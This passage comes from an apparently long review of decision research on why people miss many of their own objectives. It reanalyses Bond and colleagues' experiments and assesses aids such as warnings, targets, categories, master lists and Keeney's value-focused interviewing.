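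His main evidence is that people reverse their preferences when researchers ask about them differently. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second higher 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% asked more for the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this result but replicated it. Other economists finally eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

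Asking people to write a list of objectives and asking them to check objectives on a list are also two ways of asking the same question. Calling an objective "missed" assumes that the checked list is correct and the written one incomplete. If Slovic is right, neither list is a better record of what the person really wanted, and the student who wrote down seven objectives may have had only seven at that moment.

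The gambling evidence only partly supports this, however. Everyone in the casino wanted to win chips and avoid losing them, both when choosing and when setting prices. The method of asking changed how much weight they gave to the odds and to the amounts. That is a good reason to distrust the exact ratings students gave their objectives, but it doesn't show that students acquired new ones. Slovic's claim that people sometimes add new attributes to a problem to strengthen the case for one option is closer to showing this. A student who already preferred a famous company might see prestige on the master list and come to believe it had always mattered to them.

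There is also some evidence that seeing an objective on a list does not always make people want it. The students in the 2008 study left about half of the master list unchecked, and they gave the bogus objective a low rating even though it appeared among objectives they had chosen themselves. In 2010, Bond and colleagues compared students who began with blank lines, category headings or a few examples, and found no significant difference in the number of items they then checked. This comparison is weak evidence, because all three groups saw the same master list, which could have influenced them equally.

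Another result from 2010 is mild evidence against the idea that people construct their objectives by working through a decision. Students who had already chosen an internship listed 6.2 objectives unaided, and those who were still choosing listed 6.6. If the idea were right, the students who had already chosen should have listed more.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, accept that people often construct preferences and ask how to help them do it well. Like Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), they compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and they propose a building code for interviewers to guard against faults in the construction. They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is to design something or to predict behaviour. That distinction seems relevant to master lists. Someone who wants to predict which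 internship a student will take may do better with the unaided list, because the student will probably decide with those objectives in mind. There is more reason to use the longer list when the aim is to help the student choose well.

By contrast, Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that people have values but lack the opportunity to express them. She writes about the environment, where researchers often ask people what they would pay for a wetland. Someone can care a great deal about a wetland and have no idea how to answer.

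Fischhoff (2005) takes a position in between, that people work out their answer to a specific question from more general values they already hold. This fits objectives rather well. Cibulski and Bruckner (2025) side with the constructive view in *Towards Understanding Decision Problems As a Goal of Visualization Design*. They mention a car buyer who raises the budget after discovering better warranties. The buyer may never have wanted a warranty before, but presumably did want to avoid large repair bills, and a warranty is a means to that. In this report's terms, the buyer added a means objective that serves a fundamental objective they already had. Many recognized objectives could be like this. A student may never have considered "Provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", for example, but it may still serve the student's old wish for a good career.

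Bond and colleagues (2010) write that people must either recall objectives that already exist in their minds or construct them from more general knowledge. Their data cannot show how often people do each, because they counted means and fundamental objectives together.

The difference matters most to whoever writes the master list. If people already hold the objectives, the list is only a reminder, and a badly chosen item does little harm because people will leave it unchecked. If the list helps to create objectives, its author has some influence over what people end up wanting. Slovic reports a similar worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors who ask patients to choose their own treatment. If the doctor's explanation of the options shapes what the patient wants, the doctor can't claim to have no part in the choice. MacLean thinks doctors should accept this role consciously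 and avoid dominating the patient, though he offers no simple guidelines.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would recruit a few hundred students about to choose an internship and ask them all to list their objectives unaided. It would then randomly assign them to see a master list either before the decision or only after the internship is over. The study would need four further features.

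The master list should contain decoys, so that researchers can estimate *f*. Researchers can't easily be sure that an item is irrelevant to a given student, but pairs of opposites would help. Someone who checks both "is in a big city" and "is in a small town" is probably being agreeable. The researchers should also randomly give some students a short list and others a longer one that divides each item into two or three. Outsiders should do the matching. Several weeks later, the students who saw the list should check it again without seeing their earlier answers.

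These features would catch idle agreement and the effect of fineness, but they would not distinguish an objective the student always held from one the list created, because a created objective can last too. The group that sees no list until the end is meant to help make that distinction. Before the internship, these students would give each of their real offers an overall rating, and afterwards they would say how satisfied they were. Other people would score the offers on the master list, so that the students would not read its items. If students who had never seen "interact with senior managers" still preferred offers that provided it, and were happier when they got it, they must have cared about it in some form already.

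| | Held but not recalled | Idle agreement | Created by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Few checked | Many checked | Few checked |
| Second check weeks later | Mostly the same items | Many different items | Mostly the same items |
| Ratings of real offers by students who have seen no list | Higher when an offer serves the missed objectives | Unrelated to them | Unrelated to them |
| Later satisfaction of the same students | Higher when the internship served them | Unrelated to them | Unrelated to them |

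The last two rows would need the most students, since a few offers per person reveal little about any single objective. A critic could also reply to both that people construct their satisfaction, too, when a researcher asks about it.

Nobody seems to have run such a study. Bond and colleagues came closest with their delayed ratings, but in both 2008 and 2010 they asked students to rate only the items they had already checked, apart from the two extras in the 2008 internship study. They never gave students the whole master list again to see whether they would check the same items.

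## Why objectives are missed

If at least some of the missed objectives were people's own, something must have kept them from coming to mind. In 2010, Bond and colleagues proposed two causes. People may think too shallowly, stopping before they have listed everything they care about within a topic. They may also think too narrowly, so that whole topics never occur to them. The same person can easily do both. For example, someone choosing an internship thinks too shallowly if they write "learn new skills" but forget that they also want to learn about the industry, and too narrowly if they list six objectives about their career and none about whether the summer will be pleasant.

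### Students' own explanations

The two ideas came from a survey of 94 students at a large university in the southern United States. Each student imagined buying a poster for their room from a website that sold thousands. As in the 2008 studies, they listed their own objectives and then went through a master list, which had 36 items such as "matches room décor" and "lifts my mood". On the last page, the researchers told them that people are often surprised by how many of their objectives they fail to list, and asked whether they knew why this had happened to them.

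Ten students didn't answer, and six replied that they had missed nothing. Bond and colleagues sorted the other 78 answers into types. Of these students, 28 (about 36%) blamed too little thought, with answers like "not thinking it through". Another 38 (about 49%) described thinking that was too narrow, as in "got too focused and closed my mind around only a few things". The remaining 15% couldn't put their objectives into words, saw no need to list them, or hadn't understood the task.

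These answers are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence for them. People can notice that an objective didn't come to mind, but they can't observe why it didn't. "I didn't think hard enough" is what almost anyone would say when asked why they forgot something, whether or not it was true. The wording of the question also suggested to students that they had missed objectives, so it isn't very informative that, by the researchers' count, 92% acknowledged an incomplete list. (That figure leaves out the students who didn't answer. The 78 usable answers came from 83% of everyone who took the survey.)

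The two types are also hard to tell apart. Bond and colleagues counted "didn't think about the obvious things" as narrow thinking and "lack of thought" as shallow thinking, but another reader might well have put both in the same group. They sorted the answers themselves and report no outside check. The gap between 49% and 36% is only ten students, which is weak evidence about which cause is more common. People may also think less about choosing a poster than a degree, because a poster is a small purchase.

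### Sorting the 2008 answers into categories

Bond and colleagues then looked for both causes in the data from their 2008 studies. They had sorted each master list into four categories, which they used in this analysis. For internships, the categories were tangible benefits during the internship, professional skills, influence on later job offers, and psychological benefits during the internship.

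They compared the students' lists with what they called a "random generation" model. If people don't organize their objectives by category, the chance that a checked objective was already on the unaided list should be the same in every category. For each student, the model therefore predicts:

expected self-generated objectives in a category = items checked in that category × (all self-generated objectives / all checked items)

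Priya, the imaginary student from earlier, checked 13 items and had listed 6 of them herself, so the model predicts that she listed 6/13, or 46%, of the items she checked in each category. The table shows one reasonable way to sort her items into categories.

| Category | Items checked | Expected by the model | Listed by Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on job offers (full-time offer, respected company, contacts, testing the field) | 4 | 1.85 | 2 |
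| Professional skills (new skills, industry knowledge, choosing courses) | 3 | 1.38 | 2 |
| Tangible benefits (pay, location) | 2 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Psychological benefits (enjoyment, challenge, interesting people, own project) | 4 | 1.85 | 0 |

Priya seems to have thought narrowly, since she wrote down nothing about what the summer would be like. She also forgot some objectives in two of the categories she did think about.

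Priya's emptiest category is psychological benefits, but another student's might be professional skills, so Bond and colleagues ranked each student's four categories by the number of self-generated objectives in them, then averaged by rank. In the first of the 2008 studies, on choosing an MBA program, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category, where the model predicted 1.84, and 0.58 in their emptiest, where it predicted 1.36. According to the researchers' statistical tests, both differences were far larger than chance was likely to produce. The other two studies showed the same pattern, which Bond and colleagues take as strong evidence of narrow thinking.

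(The published chart of these results labels the first study "Dissertation". None of the 2008 studies was about dissertations, and the 62 students in the analysis match the study of MBA programs.)

### How much of the pattern comes from the ranking

The pattern would look much the same if students had not thought narrowly at all. Suppose someone tosses a coin four times for each of four friends, then ranks the friends by their number of heads. Each friend can expect two heads on average, but the top-ranked friend will usually have more than two and the bottom-ranked friend fewer, even though all four had the same chances. Bond and colleagues ranked the categories by how many objectives students had listed in them, so the top category was bound to exceed its predicted count and the bottom one to fall short.

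We can estimate the size of this effect for a typical student in the first study, who checked about 14 items and had listed about 6 of them. Suppose the 14 items fall into categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the 6 are drawn at random, regardless of category. If we then rank the categories by how many of the 6 each contains, the fullest has 2.48 on average and the emptiest 0.57. With slightly less even categories of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the averages are 2.64 and 0.48.

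| | Fullest category | Emptiest category |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the random generation model | 1.84 | 1.36 |
| What students listed | 2.60 | 0.58 |
| Random draw, then ranking (4, 4, 3, 3) | 2.48 | 0.57 |
| Random draw, then ranking (5, 4, 3, 2) | 2.64 | 0.48 |

Students' lists therefore look about as lopsided as random lists would. This calculation treats every student as average, so it doesn't rule out some narrowness, but the reanalysis gives almost no evidence for it. The very low probabilities that Bond and colleagues report don't strengthen that evidence, because their tests compare the students with a prediction that ignores the ranking.

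A fairer test would rank the random lists in the same way before comparing them with the students' lists. Another would use the order in which students wrote their objectives, which the letters beside the entries record. If people think about one category at a time, neighbouring entries should come from the same category more often than in a shuffled list. Bond and colleagues report neither test, though they already had the data for both.

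The same numbers are better evidence of shallow thinking. The model's prediction implies that students had checked about 4.2 items in their fullest category and listed 2.6 of them, or about 62%. The ranking makes this category look as complete as possible, yet students still missed more than a third of it. If they had only forgotten whole topics, they would have listed everything within the topics that occurred to them. Idle checks and near-duplicate items may explain part of this gap and of the missed share overall. Calling the thinking shallow also leaves open whether students stopped looking or kept looking and found nothing.

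### How people search their memory

Bond and colleagues use memory research to explain why people would search like this. In 1953, W. A. Bousfield found that people given items in random order tend to recall them grouped by kind. Later work found the same even when the groups were not obvious. One item reminds people of similar ones, but moving to a different group takes effort. If objectives work the same way, someone who starts with salary will quickly think of bonuses and job titles but may never get to friendships.

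Bond and colleagues give the example of a company planning a factory. In the short term, its managers may want to limit construction time, cost and regulatory hurdles. In the long term, they may want room to expand and the ability to adapt to changing distribution needs. Research on how people think about time suggests that they often focus on either the near or the distant future, so managers who begin with one set of objectives may leave out the other. Bond and colleagues call this an "inherent inability" to cross the boundary between the two. That seems too strong, since people in memory experiments routinely recall items from several groups.

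The right cue can help people recall objectives they would otherwise miss. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone found in 1966 that people recall more items from a list when they see the names of the categories the items belong to. Tulving later argued that people often fail to recall something still in memory because they lack a suitable cue.

Tulving also found that people can remember more simply by trying again. Two groups learned a list of 36 words. One group alternated between reading the list and recalling what they could until they knew every word. The other group tried to recall the list three times after each reading, starting from scratch whenever they got stuck. Both groups learned the words in about the same total time, although the second group saw the list much less often. Many of the words that people could not recall at first must therefore have been in memory all along, because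 they came up on a later attempt.

Examples are riskier cues than category names. In part-list cueing experiments, people study a list and then see some of its items while they try to recall the rest. They often recall fewer of the remaining items than people who see no cues. According to *Self-paced part-list cuing*, this effect has proved very robust. It also occurs when people draw on general knowledge, as *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* notes, and listing objectives is closer to that than to recalling a studied list.

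Psychologists disagree about why seeing some items can make it harder to recall the others, an effect called part-list cueing. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* describes three main explanations. The displayed items may keep coming back to mind and block the others. People may actively suppress the others while they attend to the displayed items. Or the display may disrupt the order in which people would have searched their memory on their own. Sometimes the displayed items help recall instead. But if an adviser mentions pay and prestige when explaining the task to Priya, she may list mostly objectives related to those two.

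It isn't clear how well memory research applies to objectives because, unlike a word recalled from a studied list, an objective that someone lists on a second attempt may be newly constructed. The research makes shallow and narrow thinking plausible, but it can't show that either occurred in the 2008 studies.

### Missing causes and missing options

Bond and colleagues had already suggested in 2008 that listing objectives resembles other tasks in which people see too little of a problem, such as finding causes. Engineers judge the safety of complex systems using fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. One group of mechanics saw seven main branches, including a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They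 imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three main branches removed.

Mechanics who saw the shorter tree should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". If those who saw the full tree had put 40 of the 100 cases under the three missing branches, for example, the others should have raised "all other problems" by 40. They didn't raise it enough, which suggests that they didn't fully notice what was missing. If professional mechanics overlook a missing ignition system, it's not surprising that a house buyer overlooks a missing objective.

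In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People may judge a cause unlikely because it doesn't come to mind, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and that uncertainty about the branches added to it.

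People also leave out alternatives. One task in *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) describes a Canadian student in Oklahoma who doesn't have enough money to live on and can't take a regular job because of immigration rules. Participants list everything the student could do. In an early experiment, they thought of 12 actions on average, with individual totals ranging from 2 to 35.

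The laboratory's scoring of these lists separates depth from breadth more clearly than the reanalysis of the 2008 data does. The researchers pooled everyone's ideas and arranged them in a tree, with broad categories as limbs and the main ideas within each category as branches. Breadth is the number of limbs a person reaches, and depth is the number of branches they reach on each limb. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) gave the Canadian student's problem to 12 undergraduates and 12 graduate students in psychology.

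| Average per person | Undergraduates | Graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Actions listed | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Limbs reached | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Branches reached | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Branches per limb | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last row, which is the ratio of the two above it, shows that the two groups had almost the same depth. The undergraduates did worse because they thought of fewer kinds of solution. Narrow thinking could explain this, but so could their much shorter lists, since a longer list will touch more categories even if the writer picks ideas at random. With 12 people in each group, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

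When the same graduate students considered how their own department could keep attracting talented students, the gaps were mostly in depth. Everyone reached four or five limbs, and most people reached every kind of solution, but they varied a lot in how far they explored each one, listing from 8 to 26 branches in total. Even so, two of the 12 did not think of giving students more money, the action the group later rated highest.

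Knowledge of a subject seems to help less than one might expect. The graduate students did about as well on the Canadian's money problem as on their own department's problem. In earlier work by the same laboratory, car mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as bad as novices at listing possible explanations in their own fields. Engelmann and Gettys suspect that performance depends on a general ability to come up with many different ideas. On a test that asks for unusual uses of common objects, the graduate students had a median score of 56 and the undergraduates 30. Engelmann and Gettys admit that this doesn't settle the role of expertise, because they did not compare experts and novices of equal ability.

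These results are only suggestive about objectives, because inventing an option is not the same as remembering what one wants. The laboratory found that substantial cash rewards improved neither the number nor the quality of people's ideas, which is hard to explain if people stop early out of laziness. It also found that people who said they had run out of ideas could usually find more when asked to continue. People may well stop because they believe they have finished, which would also explain why telling the students in 2010 that their lists were probably incomplete helped them.

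## Asking again: warnings, targets, categories and examples

If people stop listing objectives because they believe they have finished, the easiest remedy is to ask them for more. In 2010, Bond and colleagues tested several ways of asking in three experiments with business students. The procedure was the same as in 2008, except that most students also got some help before they saw the master list. In the first two experiments, they tried to broaden students' thinking by giving them category names or a few sample objectives. In the third, they tried to deepen it by telling students that their lists were probably incomplete and, in some cases, how many more objectives to find.

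### A second page with categories

The first experiment was about choosing a dissertation topic. The researchers wrote to business doctoral students at a large university in the south-eastern United States. Of the 23 who volunteered, 20 finished, and 15 of those had not yet narrowed their search to one topic. They wrote an average of 7.25 objectives on a page with 25 blank lines.

The next page had five headings: academic objectives while a student, personal objectives while a student, professional objectives after graduating, personal objectives after graduating, and "other". The researchers asked students to consider each heading and add anything else that mattered to them. Students added 4.5 objectives on average, and only four added none.

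They then checked 21.9 of the 34 items on the master list. Of these, 9.6 matched something on the first page and another 2.9 matched only something on the second. We can work out the missed share with and without the second page:

first page only: 12.3 / 21.9 = 56%

both pages: (12.3 − 2.9) / 21.9 = 43%

The second page therefore closed a little under a quarter of the gap. Each line on the first page matched 1.3 items on average, while each line on the second page added only about 0.64 of an item. The other lines must have repeated something students had already covered or matched nothing on the master list.

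The 16 students who added objectives rated them 7.3 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.7 for the objectives on their first page. Bond and colleagues call these ratings nearly identical, but with so few students, their test statistic is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from zero to about 0.9 points. In the 2008 internship study, the missed objectives were rated 0.6 points below the listed ones, which is well inside that range. So the added objectives were clearly important to the students, but may have been no more important than the ones people usually miss.

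Every student got the same two pages, so the experiment can't show whether the headings helped or students only needed a second chance. Bond and colleagues acknowledge this. After the second page, they also asked students how complete they thought their lists were, but they don't report the answers. It would have been useful to know whether students who were still missing 43% of their objectives thought they had finished.

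### Categories or examples from the start

In the second experiment, students had only one attempt. The researchers asked 194 new MBA students at an orientation program to imagine that they had not yet chosen a school, and 158 completed the task correctly. One group got a page of blank lines. Another got a page with the headings "professional benefits", "professional costs", "personal benefits", "personal costs" and "other". A third group got a page whose first four lines contained examples from the master list: "school reputation", "core marketing quality", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation".

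| Average per student | Plain page | Categories | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives on the page | 9.2 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Objectives the student wrote | 9.2 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Recognized on the master list | 7.9 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| Missed share, if each group checked 18.0 items | 44% | 44% | 60% |

The last row is approximate. Bond and colleagues give the 18.0 only as an average for all three groups together.

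Students with categories wrote 3.5 more objectives than students with a plain page, but missed just as many. Bond and colleagues conclude that the categories made the lists more specific without making them more complete. For example, a student with a plain page might write "keep the cost down", while a student with two headings about costs might write "low tuition", "cheap rent" and "few extra fees". If the master list has a single item about cost, both students have covered it.

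The categories had seemed to help in the dissertation experiment, so Bond and colleagues tentatively infer that some of that benefit came from the second chance to list objectives. That seems reasonable, although the students, the decision and the categories also differed.

The examples seem to have made things worse, since students who saw them recognized 2.9 more objectives on the master list than students with a plain page. Bond and colleagues connect this to part-list cueing, but the result depends on how they counted the four examples, which they don't explain.

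The researchers adjusted the length of the lists but report no similar adjustment to the number of recognized objectives. Students with a plain page had thought of 2.24 of the four examples, so students who saw the examples would presumably have thought of about as many without help. The researchers therefore subtracted the other 1.76 from the 12.2 objectives on the page, leaving about 10.45, which is not significantly more than 9.2.

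If students could match the printed examples to the master list as if they had written them, the examples they cared about counted as self-generated, and the harm from the examples would be greater than the table suggests. If students could match only what they had written, the examples they cared about counted as recognized, including the 2.24 they would have thought of anyway. Those 2.24 would be part of the 2.9 extra omissions, leaving a difference of only about 0.7.

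The published averages make it more likely that the examples counted as recognized. If these students checked 18.0 items, only 7.2 counted as self-generated. They had written 8.2 objectives of their own, and students with a plain page matched about 1.1 items per objective, which would give about 9 items, so 7.2 is already low. If three of the 7.2 were printed examples, the students' own objectives would have matched only about four items, less than half the usual rate, and the examples would have to be remarkably harmful to cause that.

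The examples probably did little harm, but there is little sign that they helped either. Students who saw them wrote 8.2 other objectives, while students with a plain page wrote about 7 besides the ones that matched the examples. If the examples had blocked students' memory, we would expect the students who saw them to have written fewer.

The examples were also a poor test of whether examples can broaden people's thinking, because three of the four are about reputation. Reading "school reputation", "school ranking" and "faculty reputation" is unlikely to remind someone of their family or the weather. Examples from very different categories might work better. For now, an adviser has little reason to offer examples before people have written their own lists, except perhaps to show what an objective looks like. An example from an unrelated decision would be enough for that.

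### Warnings and targets

In the third experiment, 295 students in an MBA class on decision making completed an online assignment in which they listed their objectives for a summer internship. They listed 6.39 on average. The researchers then randomly assigned each student one of six requests to add more.

The simplest request was for students to review their lists and add any appropriate objectives they had missed. The other five began with a warning that, according to research, people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that the ones they miss are just as important as the ones they list. This was followed by encouragement to think a little more deeply, on the grounds that most people can find more objectives, including some of their most important ones, without much extra effort.

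After the warning, one group could add any further objectives they thought of. Three other groups had a target of at least three, six or nine more. The last group could add any number and also saw four categories: tangible benefits, intangible benefits, professional skills and attractiveness to employers. (The group sizes in the table are not in the published article, but they follow from its percentages and test statistics.)

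| Request | Students | Added at least one | Average added, all students | Average added by those who added any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 40 | 20% | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| Warning | 65 | 88% | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| Warning, at least three more | 52 | 87% | 3.08 | 3.56 |
| Warning, at least six more | 50 | 94% | 3.90 | 4.15 |
| Warning, at least nine more | 45 | 87% | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Warning and categories | 43 | 81% | 3.56 | 4.37 |

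The plain review did very little, as four out of five students added nothing. An interviewer who ends with "Is there anything else?" will probably get a similar result.

Students who read the warning added five times as many objectives as those who did not. Most of the increase came from students who would otherwise have added none. Among those who added any, the average rose only from 2.75 to 3.16. Students who had already chosen an internship added about as many objectives (3.14) as those who were still looking (3.16).

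We can't tell which part of the warning worked. Bond and colleagues describe it as a reminder that people often overlook objectives and that more effort usually helps, but it also included an instruction to think more deeply, which the plain review lacked. Anyone who wants the same effect should probably use the whole warning, but change "just as important" to "nearly as important", because the 2008 ratings support only the weaker claim.

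The researchers set targets because studies of motivation suggest that people do better with a specific goal that is difficult but attainable. A target of three added little to the warning, perhaps because students who read only the warning already wrote almost three more objectives. With higher targets, students wrote roughly one extra objective for every three added to the target. Most students with a target of nine fell well short of it, but they were as likely to add at least one objective as those with a target of three. The researchers didn't try a target above nine, so we don't know how high a target would make students give up.

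Even so, the target accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how many objectives students in these three groups added. Some people will write many more objectives whatever the target, and others will write hardly any.

The average was 2.77 with the warning alone and 3.56 with categories added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, the three experiments give only weak evidence that categories help people who are already trying to think of more objectives.

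### Whether the added lines filled the gaps

The biggest problem with the third experiment is that its main result is the number of lines students wrote, while the second experiment shows that students can write more lines and still miss as many objectives. A student who needs six objectives and has just read that most people can find more can easily split one they already have. "Learn new skills" might become "learn to negotiate" and "learn to build financial models". This would count as progress in the table above even though the student had thought of nothing new.

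The students later checked and matched items on a master list, so Bond and colleagues could have counted how many omissions each request prevented, but they report only the lines.

Students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), and the paper concludes that the requests did not just produce trivial objectives. But students rated only the items they had checked on the master list, so an added line that matched no item would have received no rating, and the most trivial lines were probably the least likely to match. The ratings also can't rule out splitting, because someone who split an important objective would give the pieces high ratings too.

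The figures for the plain review may contain a trace of unmatched lines. Bond and colleagues write that only six students in this group added any objectives, whereas 20% of 40 students is eight. Perhaps two students added lines that matched nothing, but this is a guess. (The objectives that the six added had an average rating of 8.41, higher than the original ones. With six people, that doesn't mean much.)

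The dissertation experiment is the best guide to what the added lines were worth, because students there also had a second attempt and the researchers reported the matches. Each added line reduced the number of missed objectives by about 0.64. Suppose the same were true of the students in the 2008 internship study, who checked 14.8 items and had missed 7.9 of them. After a warning, their missed share would be:

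(7.9 − 0.64 × 2.77) / 14.8 = 41%

The same calculation puts the share of objectives missed at 51% after a plain review and 32% after a warning with a target of nine, compared with 53% originally. These estimates may well be too optimistic, especially for the higher targets, because students trying to reach nine will probably repeat themselves more. If the extra lines were worth as little as those in the second experiment, the missed share would not change. My best guess is that a warning closes perhaps a fifth of the gap and a high target somewhat more. Even on the optimistic estimate, people would miss about a third of their objectives.

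### In what order to ask

Bond and colleagues turn their results into advice for anyone facing a significant decision, which amounts to four steps:

1. Write down your objectives without any help.
2. Assume that the list is incomplete, and try to add about as many objectives again.
3. Go through some categories and look for objectives in each. If you can't think of suitable ones, use general pairs such as short-term and long-term, or personal and professional.
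4. If someone has already published a list for this kind of decision, such as a consumer guide or a comparison website, read it and add whatever matters to you.

They also suggest keeping the list and adding to it over time, as Franklin recommended, and asking other people who face the same decision what they care about. In a group, each member should finish a list before any discussion, because hearing others' ideas can draw people away from their own. An analyst can then ask why each objective matters, which often reveals more objectives.

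Priya, the imaginary student with six objectives for her internship, now tries to find six more. She might think of making useful contacts, finding out whether the field suits her, getting a good reference and earning enough for rent, though the last is close to an objective she already has. When she looks at the categories "personal" and "professional", she notices that nearly everything on her list is professional, and adds "enjoy the summer" and "meet interesting people". When she reads the master list, she recognizes three objectives she had missed instead of seven, so her missed share is 3/13, or 23%, instead of 54%. Most people would not do this well.

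Bond and colleagues recommend doubling the list because people in their experiments typically listed 30% to 50% of their relevant objectives at the first attempt and were unlikely ever to find them all. The closest test of this advice was the target of six more objectives, about as many as the average student had listed at first. Students with that target lengthened their lists by about 61%, so it is reasonable to ask people to double their lists, but they will not necessarily manage it.

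No experiment has compared this order with any other, but there is a good reason to begin with one's own list. It takes a few minutes, and people can read a prepared list later, but once they have read it, they can't find out what they would have written without it. Putting the warning second also makes sense, because it requires no knowledge of the decision and has the clearest effect. The evidence for the third step, categories, is weaker. Categories didn't reduce omissions when students saw them from the start, and they added little to the warning. They are still worth trying because they take little effort.

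Bond and colleagues also support asking twice by citing research on numerical estimates. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that the average of a person's first and second guesses is more accurate than either guess alone. The comparison is rather loose. Averaging works because errors in the two guesses partly cancel out, and adding objectives to a list doesn't remove the ones that don't belong there.

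### Later tests

Researchers have done little to follow up on the warning and the targets, although these were the most promising of the aids and are the easiest to copy. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the third experiment that counts matched objectives instead of lines.

Categories were tested at least once more, in the Swiss wastewater decisions, where Haag and colleagues found that only a master list substantially increased the number of objectives. Aubert and colleagues' card game for wastewater planning combines five aids: an individual list, categories, the strengths and weaknesses of the options, the perspectives of different stakeholders, and a master list. They planned to compare the game with a workshop in which people would get the same information on sheets of paper, but did not carry this out. The comparison would have shown whether the game helps, but not which of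 the five aids were responsible.

Aubert and colleagues also write that a warning combined with "generic objectives" was the most effective technique in the 2010 experiments. If they mean the categories, the results don't support this. Students given a target of six or nine added more objectives than students given categories, and the categories were not reliably better than the warning alone.

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of related prompts, but these were meant to help people think of alternatives rather than objectives.

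The last step, reading a prepared list after writing one's own, has received more attention. Sin, Murphy and Lamas (2019) tested it on Americans who had not yet retired, using an online panel designed to represent the country. Participants wrote down and ranked their three main investment goals. They then saw these goals mixed at random with 17 common ones, such as "to buy a house" and "to retire early", and ranked them all. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish, took too long or gave frivolous answers. Of the remaining 307, about 26% put a different goal first after seeing the list, and about 73% changed at least one of their top three.

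Sin and colleagues conclude that asking people for their goals on the spot mostly reveals what is on their minds. That may be true, but they had no group that ranked its goals twice without seeing the list, so we don't know how many people would have changed their answers anyway. With about 20 goals to rank, slight indecision could change one of the top three. They also asked for only three goals, so a participant could leave out a fourth without having forgotten it.

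Some of the changes also look more like better wording than newly discovered goals. People who had written "grow wealth" switched to goals such as "to be better off than my peers" or "to feel secure about my finances now", which explain why they want the wealth. About 15% had named paying off debt, which was not on the prepared list. Someone who replaces it with feeling financially secure has moved from a means objective to a more fundamental one. This is an improvement, since it may help them think of other ways to become secure, but they haven't recovered a missed objective.

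The 2010 experiments are better evidence that a prepared list is worth reading even after people have used the other aids. In the dissertation experiment, students had already written two pages when they saw the master list, and they recognized 9.4 more objectives on it, over three times as many as the second page had added. They probably checked some of these without much thought, because they checked nearly two thirds of the master list, compared with about half in the 2008 studies. But even if only half of the 9.4 were real objectives, the master list would have added more than the second page did.

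## Value-focused questioning

An interviewer can follow up on a person's answers, whereas a printed warning or target is the same for everyone. If Priya writes "avoid wearing a suit", the interviewer can ask what she has against suits, and her reply may reveal an objective that nobody would have thought to put on a master list. Decision analysts who work this way mostly follow Keeney, whose 1992 book offers techniques for prompting objectives and a procedure for organizing them. An interview can easily take an hour per person, so it needs to uncover more objectives than asking people a second time would.

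### The interview

Keeney starts by having the person complete the sentence "I want to decide …". The wording affects which objectives seem relevant. For example, "which internship offer to accept" excludes starting a business, but "how to spend the summer" includes it. The person then writes down anything they hope to achieve, in any form, which rarely takes more than ten minutes. When they stop, Keeney challenges them to double the list, pointing out that a decision with effects lasting months or years deserves more than ten minutes of thought.

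The devices come after this. The table lists the main ones, with a question for each that an analyst might ask Priya.

| Device | Sample question | Why it may help |
|---|---|---|
| Wish list | If you could have any internship at all, what would you want from it? | People leave out wishes they think are unrealistic |
| Alternatives | Describe the best internship you can imagine, and the worst. What is good or bad about them? | Judging a concrete option is easier than describing one's values |
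| Problems and shortcomings | What was wrong with your last job? | A complaint usually implies an objective |
| Consequences | Suppose you regret your choice in September. What happened? | It draws attention to what follows the choice |
| Goals and constraints | Have you ruled out any offers, and why? | A limit usually protects something the person wants |
| Other people's perspectives | What would your parents worry about if you took this job? | Other people notice different effects |
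| Strategic objectives | What do you want from your working life as a whole? | Some aims last longer than any one decision |
| Generic objectives | What do you want for your health, your finances and your friendships? | Some aims matter in most decisions |

Constraints need the most care. If Priya says that she won't take less than $5,000 a month, an analyst who accepts this as a rule has to reject an excellent internship that pays $4,900. Asking what the money is for turns the limit into an objective that Priya can trade off against others. *Value focused thinking: a chapter by chapter summary*, a LessWrong post about Keeney's book, says that people rarely make strategic decisions, but that knowing their strategic objectives helps them work out what they want from narrower ones.

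Keeney objects to starting from alternatives, but he does have the analyst ask about them, only to hear what is good or bad about each. The alternatives can be imaginary. Asking about generic objectives is much like showing people categories, which added little to the warning in the 2010 experiments. Nobody seems to have tested the devices separately, so an analyst who is short of time has little basis for choosing among them.

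When several people have a stake in the decision, Keeney interviews them separately and may then bring them together to look for objectives that all of them missed. Someone deciding alone can ask a few friends to read the list and suggest additions.

### Asking why, and asking how

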